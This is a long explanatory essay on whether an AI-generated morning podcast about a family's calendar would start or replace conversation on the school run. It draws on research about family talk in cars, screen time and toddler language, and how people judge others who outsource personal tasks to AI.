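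The podcast could also make Maya familiar with ChatGPT before she uses it herself. If Ana kept it up until Maya turned 13, when she could open an account with her mother's permission, Maya would have heard roughly 720 episodes. That might make her more likely to confide in a chatbot, but this is a guess. From 13, the parental controls would apply to her, and Ana would no longer hear everything ChatGPT told her.

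## Does listening in the car replace family talk or start it?

Hirsch assumes that a family playing the podcast would otherwise be talking. The best defence of the podcast is that it starts conversation, for example when hearing about the match prompts Maya to mention her missing gloves. Researchers don't appear to have tested either idea on a family podcast, but they have filmed families in cars, recorded toddlers near televisions and given parents software that suggests things to say.

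### What families do on the drive

Noy (2012), in *Inhabiting the Family-Car*, studied the school trips of five families in Jerusalem by giving the children a camcorder. The article analyses how people in the front and back seats used the layout of the car to take sides in a single argument or keep out of it. One argument isn't enough to establish how often families quarrel on the way to school, but the talk a podcast displaces won't always be close conversation. If a podcast replaced a fight over whose turn it was to sit in front, the family would talk less but wouldn't miss the fight.

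*Car talk* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2012) gives a fuller account, based on film of 32 middle-class Los Angeles families with two working parents. One mother said that after school her children, aged eight and ten, went to separate rooms and didn't speak for the rest of the day, but that in the car they "talk about everything". Another mother spent five minutes of an 11-minute drive to school testing her children on spelling lists she had propped against the steering wheel. Other drivers ate breakfast, put on make-up or made phone calls, while their passengers read, drew or played electronic games. Some attempts at conversation failed, as when a father pointed out boats in a marina to his five-year-old son, who responded by singing.

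Children also have to compete for the driver's attention. Eilittä, Haddington and Vatanen (2021), in *Children seeking the driver's attention in cars*, examined seven hours of Finnish and English family video for moments when a child called to a driver who was already talking to another passenger. The driver might answer, ignore the child or put the child off, depending partly on how the child phrased the call and when it came. A podcast gives Maya one more voice to talk over. But Ana isn't in conversation with the recording, so she may be readier to answer than a driver who is talking to another passenger.

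These researchers studied how people talk in cars but didn't measure how much they talk, so they give no figure for what a family might lose. Parents' accounts suggest that it varies. In *SCENIC* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), eight parents in China described their drives with children aged six to eleven. The families mostly talked, about school, family plans or whatever was outside the window. But some parents said their children got bored on long or familiar routes, and many worried that families were turning to electronic devices to keep children quiet. The school run is a very familiar route, so on some mornings the podcast would replace a tablet rather than a conversation.

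### Hearing about yourself in the car

In two scenes in *Car talk*, someone reads aloud a text about a child who is in the car, which is close to what Altman proposed.

Leslie, aged ten, is on her way home from a parent-teacher conference with her parents and brother, and her mother is reading out the teacher's comments from her report card. When the car stops at a red light, her mother turns to her and reads six compliments in a row. Her father, who can now take his eyes off the road, nods and raises a fist in congratulation. When the light changes, her mother stops reading and praises Leslie in her own words. The teacher wrote the text, much as ChatGPT would write Ana's, and the family used it to celebrate Leslie.

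Sandra, who is eleven, wants to read her Student of the Week certificate to her sisters. Molly, who is five, mimics her. Sandra puts the paper in her lap, tells Molly off, waits for her sisters' attention, and starts again. When she finishes, her mother congratulates her, and eight-year-old Laura asks what "apparent" means.

Both texts got people talking, which supports the case made by the podcast's defenders. But in both cases the person reading aloud could see how the others were reacting. Leslie's mother read most of the comments while the father was free to join in, and Sandra waited until Molly had finished teasing her. A recording of the certificate would have kept playing through the teasing. Ana can pause her podcast, but she has to notice when to do so while also watching the traffic. She can also expect Leo to tease Maya during the match report, much as Molly teased Sandra about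 the certificate.

### Televisions, phones and toddlers

The best measurements of media and family talk come from much younger children. *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Haag and colleagues, 2024) followed 220 Australian families. Every six months from the age of 12 months to 36 months, the child spent a day at home wearing a shirt with a small recorder in the pocket. Software counted the words adults spoke nearby, the child's sounds and the "conversational turns". *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*, which used the same system, describes a turn as an adult and child speaking one after the other within five seconds. Brushe's researchers then listened to the electronic noise on the recordings to separate screens from other sources, such as music and microwaves.

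At 36 months, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer sounds from the child and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. The children averaged 172 minutes of screen time on the recording day, so Brushe and colleagues calculated that they could be missing 194 conversational turns a day.

That calculation takes the figure of 1.1 at face value, but the figure looks too large for screen time simply to be displacing talk. The three-year-olds averaged 734 turns over a 16-hour recording, which is about 0.8 turns a minute, or one a minute if they were awake for 12 of those hours. Each extra minute of screen time went with 1.1 fewer turns, slightly more than an average minute contains. Perhaps screens displace the chattiest parts of the day, or leave everyone quieter afterwards. But families who have the screen on a lot may also talk less when it is off. The result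 also depends on the statistical model. At 36 months, more screen time went with fewer turns only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the mother's education, her distress and the number of other children at home.

An older study, by Christakis and colleagues in 2009, partly avoids this problem by comparing days when a child heard a lot of television with days when the same child heard little, so differences between families largely cancel out. As Brushe and colleagues summarise it, the 329 children, aged two months to four years, heard 770 fewer adult words for each additional hour of audible television, or about 13 fewer a minute. They also made fewer sounds and took fewer conversational turns. A child may still watch more television on days when it rains or a parent is exhausted, but this is better evidence that the television itself reduces talk.

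Other research on small children has similar findings. A review, *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, reports that background television affects the quantity and quality of interaction between parents and children under three. In *Dyadic Interactions, Communication and Regulation Skills*, toddlers in Buenos Aires and their caregivers played together for five minutes with a mobile phone and five with traditional toys. Both the toddlers and the caregivers interacted more, in words and gestures, when they had the toys.

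It's fair to conclude that screens tend to reduce talk between parents and toddlers, but that conclusion is harder to apply to Maya and Leo. A child, and sometimes the parent, looks at a screen, whereas audio leaves everybody free to look at the road or each other. Brushe's team counted music separately, so their result isn't about sound on its own. Children under two also have trouble understanding speech from a screen, according to the review, so a programme gives them little to talk about, while Maya understands every word of her podcast, which is about her.

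Her age could also make things worse. A baby soon loses track of an adult programme, but a nine-year-old can follow a good story in silence for the whole drive. In a Science Media Centre comment on the Australian study, an outside researcher suggested that reduced contact with a parent might do less harm if what the child watched was educational and right for her age. That may be true, but it wouldn't satisfy Hirsch, who was asking about family talk.

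### Questions written by a machine

Brushe and colleagues don't expect families to give up screens. They recommend that parents watch with their children and talk about what they see, but it is hard to find out whether parents do. In *Daily television exposure, parent conversation during shared television viewing and socioeconomic status*, researchers asked parents how often someone talked with the child about the programmes during shared viewing, from "never" to "often". A parent can truthfully answer "often" and still talk less than with the television off. A survey of families who play children's podcasts would have the same weakness. It would also miss families who tried podcasts, found that everyone went quiet, and stopped.

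Researchers can learn more by changing what a family hears or sees and counting what happens. In *ContextQ*, Smith, Prasad and colleagues (2024) built a reading app that shows the parent a question at the bottom of each page. A language model writes the questions and checks them against criteria that the researchers refined with a literacy expert. Twelve parents each read two 300-word stories to a child aged four to six, first a plain version and then one with questions.

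| Average turns about the story | Plain story | Story with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 13.4 | 30.8 |
| Child | 10.6 | 25.1 |

Talk more than doubled, and parents asked the questions. But the plain story always came first, so some of the increase could have come from families relaxing or getting used to the app. The researchers had also told families that the study was about conversations during reading. Four of the five authors worked at Apple, and the families read on iPads. The researchers presented the study mainly as a way to learn how parents reacted, and twelve families is about the right number for that.

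These reactions can help anyone writing a podcast script. Parents disliked questions that made the child repeat the story, such as what the mouse had promised the lion. They preferred questions about feelings or the child's own life. In a podcast about Maya's match, "What time do you play?" would only make her repeat what ChatGPT has just told her. "Have you ever had to go back to something after it went badly?" is about her own life, and might bring up the five goals she let in last week. ChatGPT could ask it without knowing about the goals.

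The result is hard to apply to the car, however. A parent who stops to talk during a story can finish the page afterwards, so the talk adds to the reading and bedtime gets later. The length of the school run depends on traffic, so the family can't extend it to make room for talk, and while the audio plays they either talk over it or don't talk.

### AI in the back seat

Chen and colleagues have come closest to testing AI audio on a real drive. Their system, SCENIC, follows the car's location, tells a story about each landmark as it comes up and asks questions that the child answers aloud. Ten children from seven families tried it on one or two drives of 20 to 47 minutes, with a researcher in the back seat. The children liked it. They remembered an average of 0.9 places on the route when asked before the drive and 3.9 when asked afterwards, although people remember more of a drive that has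 just ended anyway.

Chen and colleagues concluded that SCENIC "preserved the valuable family time" and gave families something new to talk about. They saw parents encourage children to ask questions and help with difficult ones, and some children ignored a question and talked to their parents about the landmark instead. But they didn't compare drives with and without SCENIC or measure how much parents and children talked to each other. A system that chats with a child for half an hour could easily have reduced that talk. SCENIC is also more like a chatbot than a podcast.

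In a secondary comparison, the SCENIC researchers asked parents what they would say to a child when passing particular places, and set the answers against SCENIC's questions. Education researchers judged that 78 per cent of SCENIC's questions called for analysis, judgement or invention, compared with 20 per cent of the parents'. More than half of the parents' questions only required the child to remember something. This suggests that software can help with what to ask, though a dull question from someone who wants to know the answer can still start a good conversation.

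Most other work on AI and family talk is about reading. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of such research, includes studies of parents and children reading together with AI, and one of bedtime stories for children whose parents live away from them. The technology in that last study makes up for a parent's absence, but Ana is in the car with her children.

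### Three ways to build the programme

Families could make quite different things from Altman's suggestion.

The first is a programme that fills the whole drive. At 150 words a minute, 20 minutes needs a 3,000-word script every morning. A calendar with one soccer match in it doesn't contain enough material for that, so most of the programme would be news and padding. The family has to talk over the audio or pause it, which is hard for the children to do. In an interview for Forum Vies Mobiles' *Technology and the family car* about research with 12 British families, a researcher explained that a child in the front seat can discuss a device with the driver, but that parents find it hard to step in when something happens in the back.

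Ana's three-minute programme could end with a question instead. Google's NotebookLM turns documents into a chat between two synthetic hosts, who almost always finish by asking what "you", the listener, think, according to *AI-generated podcasts* (2025). Someone listening alone on headphones has nobody to tell. In a car, the question can start a conversation only if someone takes it up, as Ana can. There is some evidence that a recorded character's question can get families talking. Smith and colleagues describe earlier electronic books for young children in which an on-screen character asked questions. Parents and children talked more with each other, and parents asked more questions of their own on the pages where the character was absent.

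The last possibility is to drop the audio and send the questions to Ana. She reads three over breakfast, picks one and asks it in the car. Nothing covers the children's voices, and she can abandon the question if Leo has something better to say. But she has to remember it. Several parents in the ContextQ study said they didn't start conversations at the end of the day because they were tired or had work on their minds, and mornings may not be much better. Smith and colleagues also mention StoryVisit, an app for reading with a child over a video call, in which adults used the suggested questions only about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers who built it blamed its many other features.

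Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI to the Moment*, went further and let AI advise parents during the conversation. Twenty-one parents each talked with a child aged six to eight about something difficult, such as a quarrel with a friend, in front of a laptop that could suggest what to say, summarise the discussion or speak aloud. Parents relied most on the suggestions and the summaries. They used suggested lines less when the child was sad or angry, which is sensible, since an upset child can probably tell when a parent is reading from a screen. As the sessions went on, parents used pictures more and, to a smaller extent, the AI's voice. One parent pointed out that the child might start talking to the AI instead of the parent.

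Mei and colleagues didn't record conversations without the AI for comparison, so we can't tell whether it helped. A driver also can't safely read a laptop at the wheel, so she would need to get the prompts before setting off.

### A 20-minute drive in numbers

The arithmetic shows what each design has to achieve. All the figures here are invented, including the two families.

On a morning without audio, a talkative family averages two turns a minute between parent and children, and a quiet one averages one every two minutes. While a podcast plays, talk falls by three-quarters. A question that doesn't work changes nothing, but one that works gets either family talking at three turns a minute for five minutes, after which they go back to normal.

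| Morning | Turns, talkative family | Turns, quiet family |
|---|---|---|
| No audio | 40 | 10 |
| Podcast for the whole drive | 10 | 2.5 |
| Three-minute podcast, nobody takes up the question | 35.5 | 8.9 |
| Three-minute podcast, the question works | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| No audio, the parent asks a question and it works | 45 | 22.5 |

In the fourth row, the talkative family's total of 40.5 turns is the sum of 1.5 during the three minutes of podcast, 15 from the conversation, and 24 during the remaining 12 minutes.

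The whole-drive podcast removes three-quarters of the talk in both families, and they can only make up for that later in the day. With the short podcast, a question that works adds half a turn in the talkative family, while one that fails removes 4.5, so it has to work on nine mornings out of ten just to avoid reducing talk overall. In the quiet family, a question that works adds more than 11 turns and one that fails removes about one, so it needs to work on only about one morning in eleven.

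Hirsch and the podcast's defenders could therefore both be right about the families they have in mind. Parents who already chat with their children all the way to school have almost nothing to gain from the podcast, while those whose children sit in silence risk very little by trying it.

The result for the talkative family depends heavily on the guesses, though. If a successful question led to ten minutes of conversation instead of five, it would need to work on only 45 per cent of mornings. Sending the question to the parent does better than the podcast whenever both questions work, because no audio takes time away from talking. The podcast could still do better overall if it plays its question every day and Ana forgets to ask hers on most days.

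### An experiment on real school runs

Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements by recording the same families on different kinds of morning:

- no audio
- three minutes of music
- three minutes of a children's podcast made by people
- three minutes of a family podcast
- no audio, with a question sent to the parent before they leave

Each family could have each of the five kinds of morning once a week for five weeks, on a different weekday each time. If Maya always heard the family podcast on Thursdays, when she has a match, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the podcast from that of the match.

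The music shows whether any sound makes people talk less. Comparing it with the podcast made by people shows what listening to speech adds, and comparing the two podcasts shows whether it matters that one is about the family. Both podcasts should end with a similar question. If only the family podcast had one, it might lead to more talk because of the question rather than because it was about Maya. The researchers shouldn't tell parents when to pause or what to say, since the study is meant to find out what parents do unprompted.

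Each child would wear a recorder like the ones in the Australian study, and the researchers would count turns with the parent during the three minutes and for the rest of the drive. Recording supper would also be worthwhile, in case Maya saves her answer until then. People would have to check a good sample of the recordings by ear, because even at home the software agreed with human listeners on only 76 per cent of children's sounds, and a car has engine noise and two children talking at once. The standard count would also leave out anything Maya and Leo said to each other.

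The number of families needed depends on how much their mornings vary. Suppose a family's count typically differs from its own average by 15 turns (also an invented figure). With five mornings of each kind from 40 families, the average difference between two kinds of morning would have a standard error of about 1.5 turns, so a loss of 4.5 would be easy to detect. The arithmetic above suggests that talkative and quiet families need separate results, which means about 80 families in all. The researchers should sort the families using an extra week of recordings made beforehand. If they used the experiment's own no-audio mornings, some families would be classed as quiet only because they happened to be tired on those days, and any audio would then seem to make them talk more.

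If talkative families took fewer conversational turns on family-podcast mornings and quiet families took no more than usual, the critics would be right about the amount of talk. If music reduced talk just as much, their complaint would apply equally to the car radio. If sending the parent a question worked at least as well as the podcast, there would be little reason to make the audio, except that some children might enjoy it.

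In the count, "Stop kicking my seat" and "I'm not" would weigh as much as a child admitting that she dreads playing in goal. So the people checking the recordings should also note what each conversation was about and who brought it up, and the researchers could ask parents each day what they had learned about their children on the drive. The study might also end before the novelty wears off. A family that hears its podcast once a week for five weeks may still find it funny at the end, but Altman proposed one every morning. The researchers would have to let some families play one daily for a term, then record them again.

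## Which family tasks people accept a machine doing

On 1 August 2026, the day after Altman suggested the family podcast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that many of the company's staff had connected ChatGPT to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that it was asking their colleagues for help. The colleagues disliked this, even when they would have been "perfectly happy" to do the same work for the person. Brockman concluded that people care a great deal about human relationships and helping each other. He wrote that they want AI to "give time back" or "enhance time together", and don't want it to become "a layer separating people".

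Brockman's post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on a software blog, mentions neither Altman nor podcasts. IT之家 wrote that Brockman seemed to share some of the critics' view, which is a fair reading. privacyux presented the post as OpenAI's president publicly contradicting its chief executive within 24 hours, but that is a guess from the timing. A defender of the podcast could also quote Brockman, because a programme that got Ana and her children talking would enhance their time together.

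In Brockman's example, the colleague spends the same ten minutes looking up the same sales figures whether a person or ChatGPT asks, so the complaint must be about who is asking. Brockman didn't say why people mind. One likely reason is that a person who asks for help owes a small favour afterwards, while ChatGPT can send many requests without owing anyone anything. OpenAI's staff presumably like AI more than most people do, so others might mind even more, although most workplaces probably get fewer of these messages.

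Families face the same problem if their organising and their relationships overlap. Peck can hand over the calendar and still satisfy Hirsch only if the calendar isn't part of how her family members relate to each other. Psychologists and designers have both studied where people separate the two.

### Love letters and dinner recipes

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, report six studies with 3,935 British participants. They pre-registered all six, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. (An earlier version, *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, had five studies and 3,649 participants, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

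The participants gave their impressions of people who used tools such as ChatGPT for a wide range of tasks. Some were practical tasks, which people value mainly for the result, such as writing computer code, a dinner recipe or a daily schedule. Others were social tasks, such as writing a love letter, an apology or wedding vows, which people value partly because a particular person does them. Many tasks are both practical and social. *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, by Collins, lists planning a city tour for a friend among the tasks. The plan provides a useful route, but the friend may also be pleased that somebody thought about what she would enjoy.

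Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy, according to *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, the University of Kent's summary of the research. They also thought less of the outsourced work. They were much less critical of using AI for code and schedules.

Claessens and colleagues also tested the most favourable case they could construct, which Gonzales describes in *Slanguage*. The user took only ideas and feedback from the AI, did the writing and was open about the help. For love letters, vows and apologies, participants still rated that person as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who had used no AI. These differences were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance, but not necessarily large. For code and recipes, participants thought the person had made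 less effort but rated them no less moral or warm.

Effort therefore matters differently in the two kinds of task. When a cook saves time by getting a recipe from ChatGPT, most people draw no further conclusion. Claessens and colleagues found that when someone saves time this way on an apology, people infer that the apology is less the writer's own and that the writer cares less about it.

Other research suggests that effort is only part of the explanation. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compares creative work made with and without AI. After the researchers adjusted for perceived effort, the gap in quality disappeared, but the AI-assisted work still seemed less authentic. The impression that a maker had put love into the work accounted for more than half of the authenticity gap, significantly more than effort did. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy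 higher*, participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones but still chose the human.

So Ana can't rely on good jokes or the evening she spent setting up the podcast to make it feel as if it came from her. Maya would have to hear some affection in it, and she might, because somebody evidently told the machine about the octopuses.

People also react this way to help from other people. ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend* describes an experiment with 208 adults, who thought a fictional friend had made less effort if AI helped to write a message, and were less satisfied with the friendship. Help from another person had a similar effect. A parent who paid an assistant to record the morning programme might get much the same response as one who used ChatGPT.

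People can be criticised for using AI even for practical tasks. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports research showing that others often judge people more harshly for relying on AI at work. Users can also feel guilty. In the five experiments described in PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous*, people felt guiltier when they imagined having AI write heartfelt messages to loved ones than when they imagined writing the messages themselves. However, they were imagining passing the AI's words off as their own. Nobody in the car would mistake a synthetic voice for Ana's, so she would have less to feel guilty about, although letter-writers in the British studies were still judged negatively when they were open about using AI.

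Claessens and colleagues measured what people think of someone who uses AI, but didn't follow couples or families to see whether their relationships suffered. Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover that ChatGPT had written her partner's vows. The harm can be real, but someone who found it funny would have had less reason to post. A stranger also knows only that Ana used ChatGPT, while Maya has nine years of other evidence about whether her mother cares.

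### A smart home made of foam board

Parents have also tried out family software by acting scenes with it in a pretend smart home. Davidoff, Lee and colleagues (2007) built the home from white foam board at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *Rapidly Exploring Application Design Through Speed Dating*. They used "speed dating" to mean showing people many possible designs in quick succession before building any of them.

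Sixteen parents from dual-income homes each acted out nine scenes over two hours, playing the mother or father of an invented family with children aged 13 and seven. The scenes concerned soccer, ballet or school, and took place when the activity was starting, during an ordinary week or on a day when something went wrong. The house also took one of three levels of initiative. If the family needed a carpool, for example, it might arrange the whole thing, ask other families and report back, or just mention who could drive. These combinations made 27 versions, and at least five parents tried each one.

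The researchers had earlier shown parents storyboards (short picture stories) about other things a house might do. The table combines reactions from both stages.

| Situation | What the house did | Parents' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A late meeting stops a parent driving to soccer | Found another driver or asked friends for the favour | Uncomfortable, and many wanted to ask in person |
| Husband and wife must settle who collects their daughter | Passed on the request or assigned the job | Welcomed, and some wanted more automation |
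| Johnny's soccer uniform is still in the dryer | Told the parent | Strong objections |
| The daughter has left her lunch at home | Told the parent to take it to school | Strongly in favour |
| Mother is away and Father can't find the ballet shoes (storyboard) | Helped with what the lesson needed | Strongly in favour |
| Annie has to get dressed for school (storyboard) | Limited her television and helped her choose clothes | Resisted |

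Parents disliked the idea of the house asking friends for favours on their behalf because they used these conversations for more than finding a driver. They wanted to know how the other family felt about the request, hear the reason for any refusal and perhaps push a little. One parent said, "I would never say no to my friends without personal contact." Nineteen years later, Brockman's colleagues similarly minded receiving requests from a machine.

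With their spouses, the same parents cared mainly about efficiency. They tolerated messages from the house that the researchers called abrupt, "bordering on rude", when the messages seemed to come from a spouse. One father preferred a quick automatic message to a call at work. Couples may accept such messages because they have plenty of other chances to be nice to each other.

privacyux mixes up these two results. The newsletter describes the scene about a couple deciding who collects their daughter, and then says families thought the saved work wasn't worth the loss of social delicacy. Davidoff and colleagues drew that conclusion about requests to people outside the home. The scene with the couple actually supports Peck, who wants software to handle exactly this sort of arrangement.

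Parents wanted to step in when a child forgot lunch, because the child would go hungry, but they wanted Johnny to be responsible for his own uniform. A boy who misses a match because his uniform is in the dryer may learn something. One father thought the house should tell Johnny about the uniform directly. A programmer might treat the lunch and the uniform as one feature, since in both cases the house notices a forgotten object and tells a parent.

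Getting Annie dressed had looked like an even better job for a machine, because parents had complained about nagging young children in the morning rush. The researchers designed the scene to relieve them of that work. One mother then asked, "Is Annie going to listen to her Mom, or to the house?" Dressing a child was stressful, but it also gave parents a chance to teach her something and to feel like good parents. They didn't mention these benefits until they considered having a machine do the job.

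Davidoff and colleagues concluded that software can't support children's activities separately from parenting. A parent helping to find a uniform is sometimes also teaching a 13-year-old to remember it, and only the parent knows when the teaching matters more. Ana's calendar shows that Maya has a match at four, but not whether Ana has decided that Maya is old enough to pack her own gloves.

In one scene, set during the dinner rush, the house told a busy parent that they always did everything they had to, no matter how busy they were. The researchers expected parents to brush this off, but more than three-quarters said thank you, and half stopped what they were doing, almost shocked with gratitude. Davidoff and colleagues took this as a sign that parents got too little thanks from their families, and didn't recommend that houses start complimenting people. Some of the parents may just have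 been polite, or acting, but most didn't reject the praise even though it came from a machine.

A study of sixteen parents in a foam-board house can't show how many families would accept a machine doing a given task, and Davidoff and colleagues say their method has no "predictive power". privacyux's claim that the study gave the verdict on Altman's idea 19 years in advance is therefore much too strong. The study is more useful for explaining why parents might refuse help that would save them work.

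### What families use a calendar for

Neustaedter, Brush and Greenberg interviewed 44 families about their calendars for a 2009 paper, which privacyux summarises. In 41 of them, or 93 per cent, the mother was the main scheduler. Both parents had jobs in 29 of the families, so the mother was the main scheduler in at least 26 of those.

Neustaedter and colleagues found that families use a calendar to see what is happening, then coordinate among themselves rather than through the calendar. Maya's match at four goes on the calendar, but her parents talk to decide who leaves work early to watch it, and often one of them remembers who went last time.

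Office calendars do more to settle plans, because one worker sends an invitation and another accepts or declines. Neustaedter and colleagues advised against building this into family calendars, because families would have to write down things they had always known, such as that Grandma doesn't drive after dark, and would end up with more work. privacyux points out that Altman was bringing a product with "Work" in its name into the home. But the advice about invitations applies only weakly to the podcast, which reads out the family's plans and doesn't ask anyone to accept or decline them.

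privacyux's better argument is that Altman's programme turns the calendar into a story and skips the talking that should come next. That would be true of a recording that ran from the front door to the school gate. After a three-minute one, Maya can still say that her gloves are at her father's, and the family can start working out how to get them.

### The podcast in four parts

Altman's suggestion combines at least four jobs: merging the family's calendars, reminding the parent what is on them, choosing what to talk about, and speaking to the children. The evidence suggests that people react differently to each.

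Merging the calendars should be the easiest task to accept. The British participants reacted mildly to a machine handling schedules, the Carnegie Mellon parents liked automatic coordination with a spouse, and the 44 families already wanted a calendar that informs everyone. It might also help the mothers who kept nearly all of those calendars, although somebody still has to type the fixtures in. People would probably stop accepting the software once it began dealing with other people. Suppose ChatGPT noticed that Ana had a dental appointment at four and messaged the mother of Maya's teammate to ask for a lift. Ana would save five minutes, but the other mother might feel much as Brockman's colleagues did.

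Reminders are nearly as safe, but it depends on who gets them and why. Ana would surely want to know that Leo's lunch is still on the kitchen counter. If Maya has forgotten her gloves, a message to Ana is open to the objection parents made about Johnny's uniform. The podcast has a small advantage because Maya hears it too and can take charge of the gloves herself, much as that father wanted for Johnny. Johnny was four years older, though, so Ana may decide to help anyway. Davidoff and colleagues recommended tools that help children make good decisions without taking over their responsibilities. A script could apply that advice with the line "Maya, have you got everything for the match?", which leaves her to remember the gloves.

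The evidence is more divided on choosing topics. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who had used AI for advice on communicating with others. Most saw another person's use of it as a sign of genuine effort. One, called Kelly in the paper, discovered that her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her, and "almost wanted to cry" because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her. A few disagreed. Phoebe thought people who used AI this way were taking "a shortcut" in building the relationship, and Maggie called it perfunctory.

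Most of these interviewees judged AI use less harshly than the British participants, who thought less of people for taking even ideas and feedback from AI. But the British participants were judging help with a letter or an apology, where the other person would read some of the AI's work. Kelly's mother had asked for advice and then had to talk to her daughter herself. The interviewees had also all used AI in this way, and people tend to be lenient about their own habits.

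If Ana reads three suggested questions over breakfast and asks one in the car, she is doing roughly what Kelly's mother did. Maya probably wouldn't mind, and might be touched if she found out. She would have more reason to mind if the questions sounded like somebody else's and her mother didn't listen to the answers.

People are most likely to resist the last part, in which the machine speaks to the children. *The Machine Speaks*, a philosophical article about chatbots and relationships, borrows the sociologist Sherry Turkle's contrast between speaking through machines and speaking to them, and adds a further step in which we "let machines speak for us". A phone call to Maya from work would be speaking through a machine, and Leo asking ChatGPT about octopuses would be speaking to one. The podcast speaks for Ana if it says things she would otherwise have said. The mother who asked whether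 Annie would listen to her mom or to the house had the same worry.

But a three-minute script can mix practical and social lines. "Maya has a match at four" is a line from a schedule, and people who don't mind software writing a schedule may not much mind a synthetic voice reading it out. "Your mum is so proud of how hard you've practised" is much closer to the love letter. If Leo's birthday is on the calendar, the programme could count down the days without offending many people, but it would be odd for it to tell him how much his family loves him. Ana can leave the affectionate lines out of the script and say them herself. The distinction between practical and social tasks may therefore be more useful for editing the podcast than for deciding whether to have one.

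A machine that speaks to children can bring a family together by accident. privacyux describes a 2019 study in which Beneteau and colleagues gave ten families the voice assistant Alexa for four weeks. When Alexa misinterpreted a request, relatives helped one another rephrase it with simpler words or a different stress. A recording takes no requests, so it would not prompt this kind of help, though a family could still react to it together.

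All these predictions stretch the findings somewhat, because the researchers were studying letters, code and imaginary houses. A version of the British experiments could test them directly by telling four groups about the same mother. ChatGPT would merge her calendars in the first group's version, remind her about the match in the second, give her questions to ask in the third, and talk to her children in the car in the fourth. Each group would then rate how caring she seems. If the fourth group rated her much lower than the third, Altman's mistake would have been the audio, as the mockery suggested. Children of Maya's age could also rate her, and Ana has most reason to worry about their ratings.

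### Whether people will get used to it

Supporters of AI can object that all of this reflects how people feel about something new. Online dating gives the objection some support. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 26 per cent of single Americans had used AI to help with their dating lives. Having a chatbot write or polish dating messages is familiar enough to have a nickname, "chatfishing". If people accept a machine's help with dating, they might well accept it on the school run.

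*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of how people discuss AI-assisted romantic messages on sites such as Reddit, describes authenticity as a boundary "actively being redrawn". Many users consider a message sincere if the feeling behind it is, even if AI helped with the phrasing. "The feelings are mine," one wrote, adding that the AI's wording just helped to get them across. On that view, Ana's affection for Maya could still be sincere if ChatGPT wrote the script.

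However, the people becoming more accepting of AI are mostly those who use it to send messages. In the same discussions, negative reactions from people who learned that a partner had used AI far outnumbered positive ones. Reddit attracts people with grievances, so the true balance is probably less lopsided. But the survey figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts people who chose to use AI and not the dates who received their messages. Senders, like Ana in the car, feel the benefit at once, but recipients, like the children, may take much longer to accept AI.

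Millions of people send birthday cards with a verse by a stranger, and hardly anyone takes offence, because we have come to expect the sender only to choose and sign the card. People could learn to accept family podcasts in the same way, with the parent picking the subjects and adding a few words at the end. Children would have to accept this too, and they might if all their friends had similar podcasts.

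People have had more than a century to get used to the idea of automatic love letters. Collins points out that a character in George Bernard Shaw's 1898 play *Candida* jokes about a device that could produce them without effort, and the play then raises the question of whether such letters would mean anything. No such device was available until recently, so this unease can't have come from bad experiences with chatbots. It also doesn't show how people will feel after decades of using them.

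Familiarity should remove some objections faster than others. A parent who doubts that ChatGPT will read the calendar correctly can watch it get the fixtures right for a month and stop worrying. That month would not reassure a child who feels that her mother should have asked about the match herself. Better software might make her feel it more, because it would do more of what her mother used to do. Phoebe and Maggie had used AI for advice themselves but still disliked the thought of others using it on them, and Brockman's colleagues, who were surrounded by ChatGPT all day, still wanted the coworker to ask.
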